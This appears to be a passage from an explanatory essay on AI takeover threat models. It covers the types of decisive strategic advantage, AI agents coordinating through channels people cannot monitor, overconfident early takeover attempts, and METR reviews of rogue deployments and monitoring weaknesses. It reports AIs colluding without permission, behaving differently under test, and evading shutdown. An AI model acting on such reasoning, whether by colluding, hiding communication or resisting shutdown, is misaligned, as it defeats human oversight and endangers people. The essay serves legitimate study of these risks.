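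Another reader argued that an AI needs to find only one kind of plan where it has a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to show that none exists. The premise that the opposition is always as good as its best attempt is also undermined because an attacker can choose the weakest point, and the best defenders may be guarding something else.

Later evidence is mixed. In late 2026, AI forecasters were only about level with the best people, while AI mathematicians were far ahead of the best human mathematicians, which fits the claim that noise limits the value of ability. But Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was the most impressive text model and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, had worked mainly in games and other simple settings. They argued that the useful training signal may shrink exponentially as tasks get longer, for the same reason that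 long chains of steps usually fail. AI agents can now complete some tasks that take a person a week, so the limit is further away than one might have guessed from their essay, though a week is still much shorter than the years they had in mind.

### One AI or several together

The premise that one AI can't reliably beat the best of many people doesn't settle what several AIs could do together. Carlsmith separates these cases in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage, which roughly means that an AI would succeed in disempowering all humans if it tried.

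| Type of advantage | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over, without help from other AI agents |
| Coordination | Several AI agents choose to take over and work together |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power within a short period, without working together |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents do so over a longer period, without working together |

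Carlsmith thinks people could prevent any single AI from getting a unilateral advantage, and should try to. They would have to keep power spread widely enough, and defences strong enough, that the rest of the world could always stop any one agent. Grilo's argument that no AI will be the best at everything supports the same hope.

But much of this defence may consist of AI. People might need a superintelligent security system to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to supervise an AI whose behaviour they can't follow. The more they rely on AIs to restrain one another, the more power the AIs hold between them. A group of specialist AIs, each the best in one field, could then succeed where none of them could alone. Karnofsky similarly argues that a balance of power between companies and governments offers little protection if the AIs on all sides prefer to cooperate with one another.

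But if a takeover needed ten AIs to cooperate and each decided independently whether to join, a single refusal would stop it. The AIs would also need a way to communicate that people couldn't monitor, and Carlsmith suggests research into preventing such communication. He notes that people don't have to use AI agents for every kind of defence, since ordinary software and other tools can do part of the work.

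AIs' choices about whether to seek power may be far from independent. A war or natural disaster could make a bid for power more attractive to many AIs at once. If one AI openly tried to take power, others might join because they expected it to win or feared that its failure would lead people to restrict them too. Uncoordinated bids spread over a longer period are easier to stop, since people have time to deal with one before the next begins.

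The definition of "one agent" therefore matters a great deal. Carlsmith roughly treats a set of AIs as a single agent if they pursue the same impartial goal and share a common origin. Copies of a model count as one agent if they pursue the same state of the world, as do successors they train to pursue it. Copies count as many agents if each one's goals concern only its own fate, as do AIs from different companies that merely happen to have similar goals. By this definition, Karnofsky's several hundred million copies could be one agent, and "one AI against many people" would be a misleading description of the contest.

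One reader objected that this sort of reasoning tells us little about real systems, since nobody worries that phone voice assistants will conspire to give everyone wrong directions. The reader wanted careful study of existing models instead. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of that kind. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, groups of agents debated with one another, chose leaders and made sacrifices for the group. AI agents can therefore coordinate without their developers' permission, at least when they come from the same company. It is much less clear whether AIs from rival companies would do so.

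### What failed human bids for power show

No person or country has ever gained control of the whole world. This is weak evidence that a far more capable AI would fail, because every past contender faced rivals of roughly equal ability. In the Gumbel model, a contender with no advantage over N rivals has one chance in N + 1 of winning, so we should expect repeated failure whether or not a far more capable agent could succeed. The record is also short. Twenty independent bids, each with a 10% chance of success, would all fail about 12% of the time.

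Contests between very unequal powers have often ended differently. European states ruled nearly all of Africa by 1914, although they relied heavily on African soldiers and local allies.

Carlsmith points out that no human today could take over the world without other people's cooperation. Fodor's examples suggest the same, since Napoleon and Genghis Khan depended on large numbers of willing followers. Anyone who depends on others can lose power when followers desert or allies change sides. An AI whose copies all shared its goal would not have this weakness, but an AI that depended on people or on other companies' AIs would.

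Some groups, such as a country's armed forces, could already seize control of their country if all their members acted together, but most of the time they don't try. Carlsmith asks how much of our comfort with this depends on these people having decent motives, and how much on other restraints that may not apply to AI. If our comfort depends mostly on their motives, the failure of past conquerors offers little reassurance about an AI whose motives are unknown.

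### The AIs that try first

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, describes a selection effect that makes early takeover attempts more likely to fail. He assumes that AI progress speeds up by no more than a factor of five, that many different AIs are near the frontier, and that they are not much more cautious than people. Such AIs would probably vary widely in how well they judged their own abilities. One might overestimate itself and try to take over the world before any of them could succeed.

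This is another case of the best of many, except that the AI that makes the attempt is the one that overestimates itself the most. Suppose 50 AIs fall two units short of the ability they need, and each one's estimate of its own ability has an independent random error with an SD of one unit. Each has only a 2.3% chance of thinking itself ready, but there is a 68% chance that at least one will. If the AIs had similar training, their errors would be correlated, making an overconfident attempt less likely.

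McCluskey expects early AIs to be good at tasks that give quick feedback, such as influencing public opinion, and worse at tasks such as fighting a war, which require theories that are hard to test in advance. An AI might still act despite its own uncertainty, to keep a rival with different goals from acting first. On his assumptions, McCluskey thinks the chance of something like this is more than 10%.

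McCluskey argues that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would not necessarily know its limits, because people's skill at judging their own predictions has little to do with their other abilities. He accepts that an AI would become good at judging its predictions, but only if it waited long enough.

A failed takeover attempt could still be disastrous. The outcomes McCluskey considers range from a useful warning to a lifeless Earth, and include cases where the AI does enormous damage and then stops working because it cannot maintain its own technology. The sceptical argument supports the claim that an early attempt would probably fail, but not the stronger claim that it would do little harm.

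If people survived a failed takeover attempt, they could learn from it. Carlsmith emphasises this in discussing the "first critical try", the first time an AI could take over if it chose to. People cannot learn from a failure at that point, but they can learn from lesser failures beforehand, including from catching AIs that try too early. They have succeeded at some hard things the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in safer conditions. Such practice works less well if AIs behave differently when they know a test is harmless. Beating AIs that overestimated their chances would also teach people little about how they would do against one that judged its chances correctly.

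### METR's judgement in October 2026

In early 2026, METR began a pilot study of the risk of rogue deployments, meaning AI agents that run without their developers' knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that agents could not yet hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or prevent one from being shut down, but that this would probably change in the coming months.

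*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), which Karnofsky co-wrote, rated the risk that autonomous actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, to be low as of July 2026.

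METR published its review of that judgement on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

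The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither, and METR says the company's feedback didn't change its conclusions.

In the sceptical argument, current safety seems to rest mostly on the premise that an AI is not yet good enough to beat its opponents, and much less on people's ability to notice and stop a dangerous system. Improving capabilities could therefore remove most of the protection. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly as models get larger.

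In November, a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

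Outsiders cannot easily check how fast this is changing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even people who saw that evidence disagreed about how to interpret some of it or were very unsure. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Cotra thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AIs that improve AI will suddenly produce systems capable of overpowering humanity.
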